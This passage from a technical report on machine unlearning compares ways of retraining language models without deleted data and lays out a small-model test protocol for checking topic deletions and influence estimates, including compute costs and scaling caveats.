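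There is more than one way to retrain a model without the deleted data. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, distinguishes between leaving the deleted examples' places in each batch empty and filling them with later examples. The two procedures produced different parameters in all four deletions tested on a 160-million-parameter model. The resulting models may still have behaved similarly, but a comparison with an influence estimate should use the kind of removal that the estimate assumes.

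If the deleted examples' places are left empty, a developer who recorded every detail of the original run can replay it from the last saved state before the first deleted example. Abdullah X reproduced the result of a separate run bit for bit for a random 5% deletion from a 2.8-billion-parameter model. But if 100 documents on a topic are scattered at random through training, the first one appears on average about 1% of the way in, so replaying the run takes almost as much computation as retraining.

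### A test on small models before a large deletion

Before deleting a topic from a large model, a developer can retrain small models without it. Yoon and colleagues suggest this as one substitute when retraining the full model is impossible. The developer can then check whether the deletion has the intended effect and whether an influence estimate predicts that effect.

1. **Retrain without parts of the topic.** Train models on a sample of the corpus that keeps the topic's share of the data, then retrain without 10%, 50%, 90% and all of the topic. Use several seeds, and include a control that removes the same amount of random text of the same kind.
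2. **Check the derivative.** Reduce the weight of the whole topic by about 1%, keeping the seed and order of examples fixed. If the influence estimate doesn't match the resulting change, the derivative is probably wrong, or training responds too irregularly for a derivative to be useful.
3. **Compare the predicted and actual sizes.** Divide the actual effect by the predicted one for each share of the topic removed. In the ridge example, most of the rise in this ratio occurs after half the topic is gone.
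4. **Compare several topics.** Delete whole topics one at a time and check whether the estimate ranks their effects correctly. An estimate can pass this check and still fail the previous one.
5. **Widen the forget set.** Repeat the full deletion while also removing near-copies, paraphrases and documents on related subjects. If the knowledge disappears only after the wider deletion, the original forget set was too narrow.

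The tests should cover more than questions about the deleted documents. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing the model on tasks that use abilities the documents may have taught, and fine-tuning it further to see whether it recovers the forgotten knowledge more easily than a retrained model learns it. Developers should also separately test performance on text they want to keep that resembles the forget set, because an update is most likely to damage performance there.

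The first step needs six versions of the data: the full sample, four partial or complete deletions, and the control. Five seeds for each version make 30 training runs. If each model has 1% of the full model's parameters and trains on 1% of its text, one run takes about 0.01% of the computation used to train the full model, and all 30 take about 0.3%.

Results from small models can still be wrong for a large one. A large model may learn abilities from the topic that a small one can't, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that the effect of deleting the same kind of sentence could grow or shrink with the size of the corpus. The estimate's error can change too. In the ridge example, the ratio of the actual to the predicted effect grows with the number of documents on the topic. The developer should therefore repeat the test with several sizes of model and corpus. If the ratio keeps rising with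 size, a correction factor measured on the small models will be too small for the large one.
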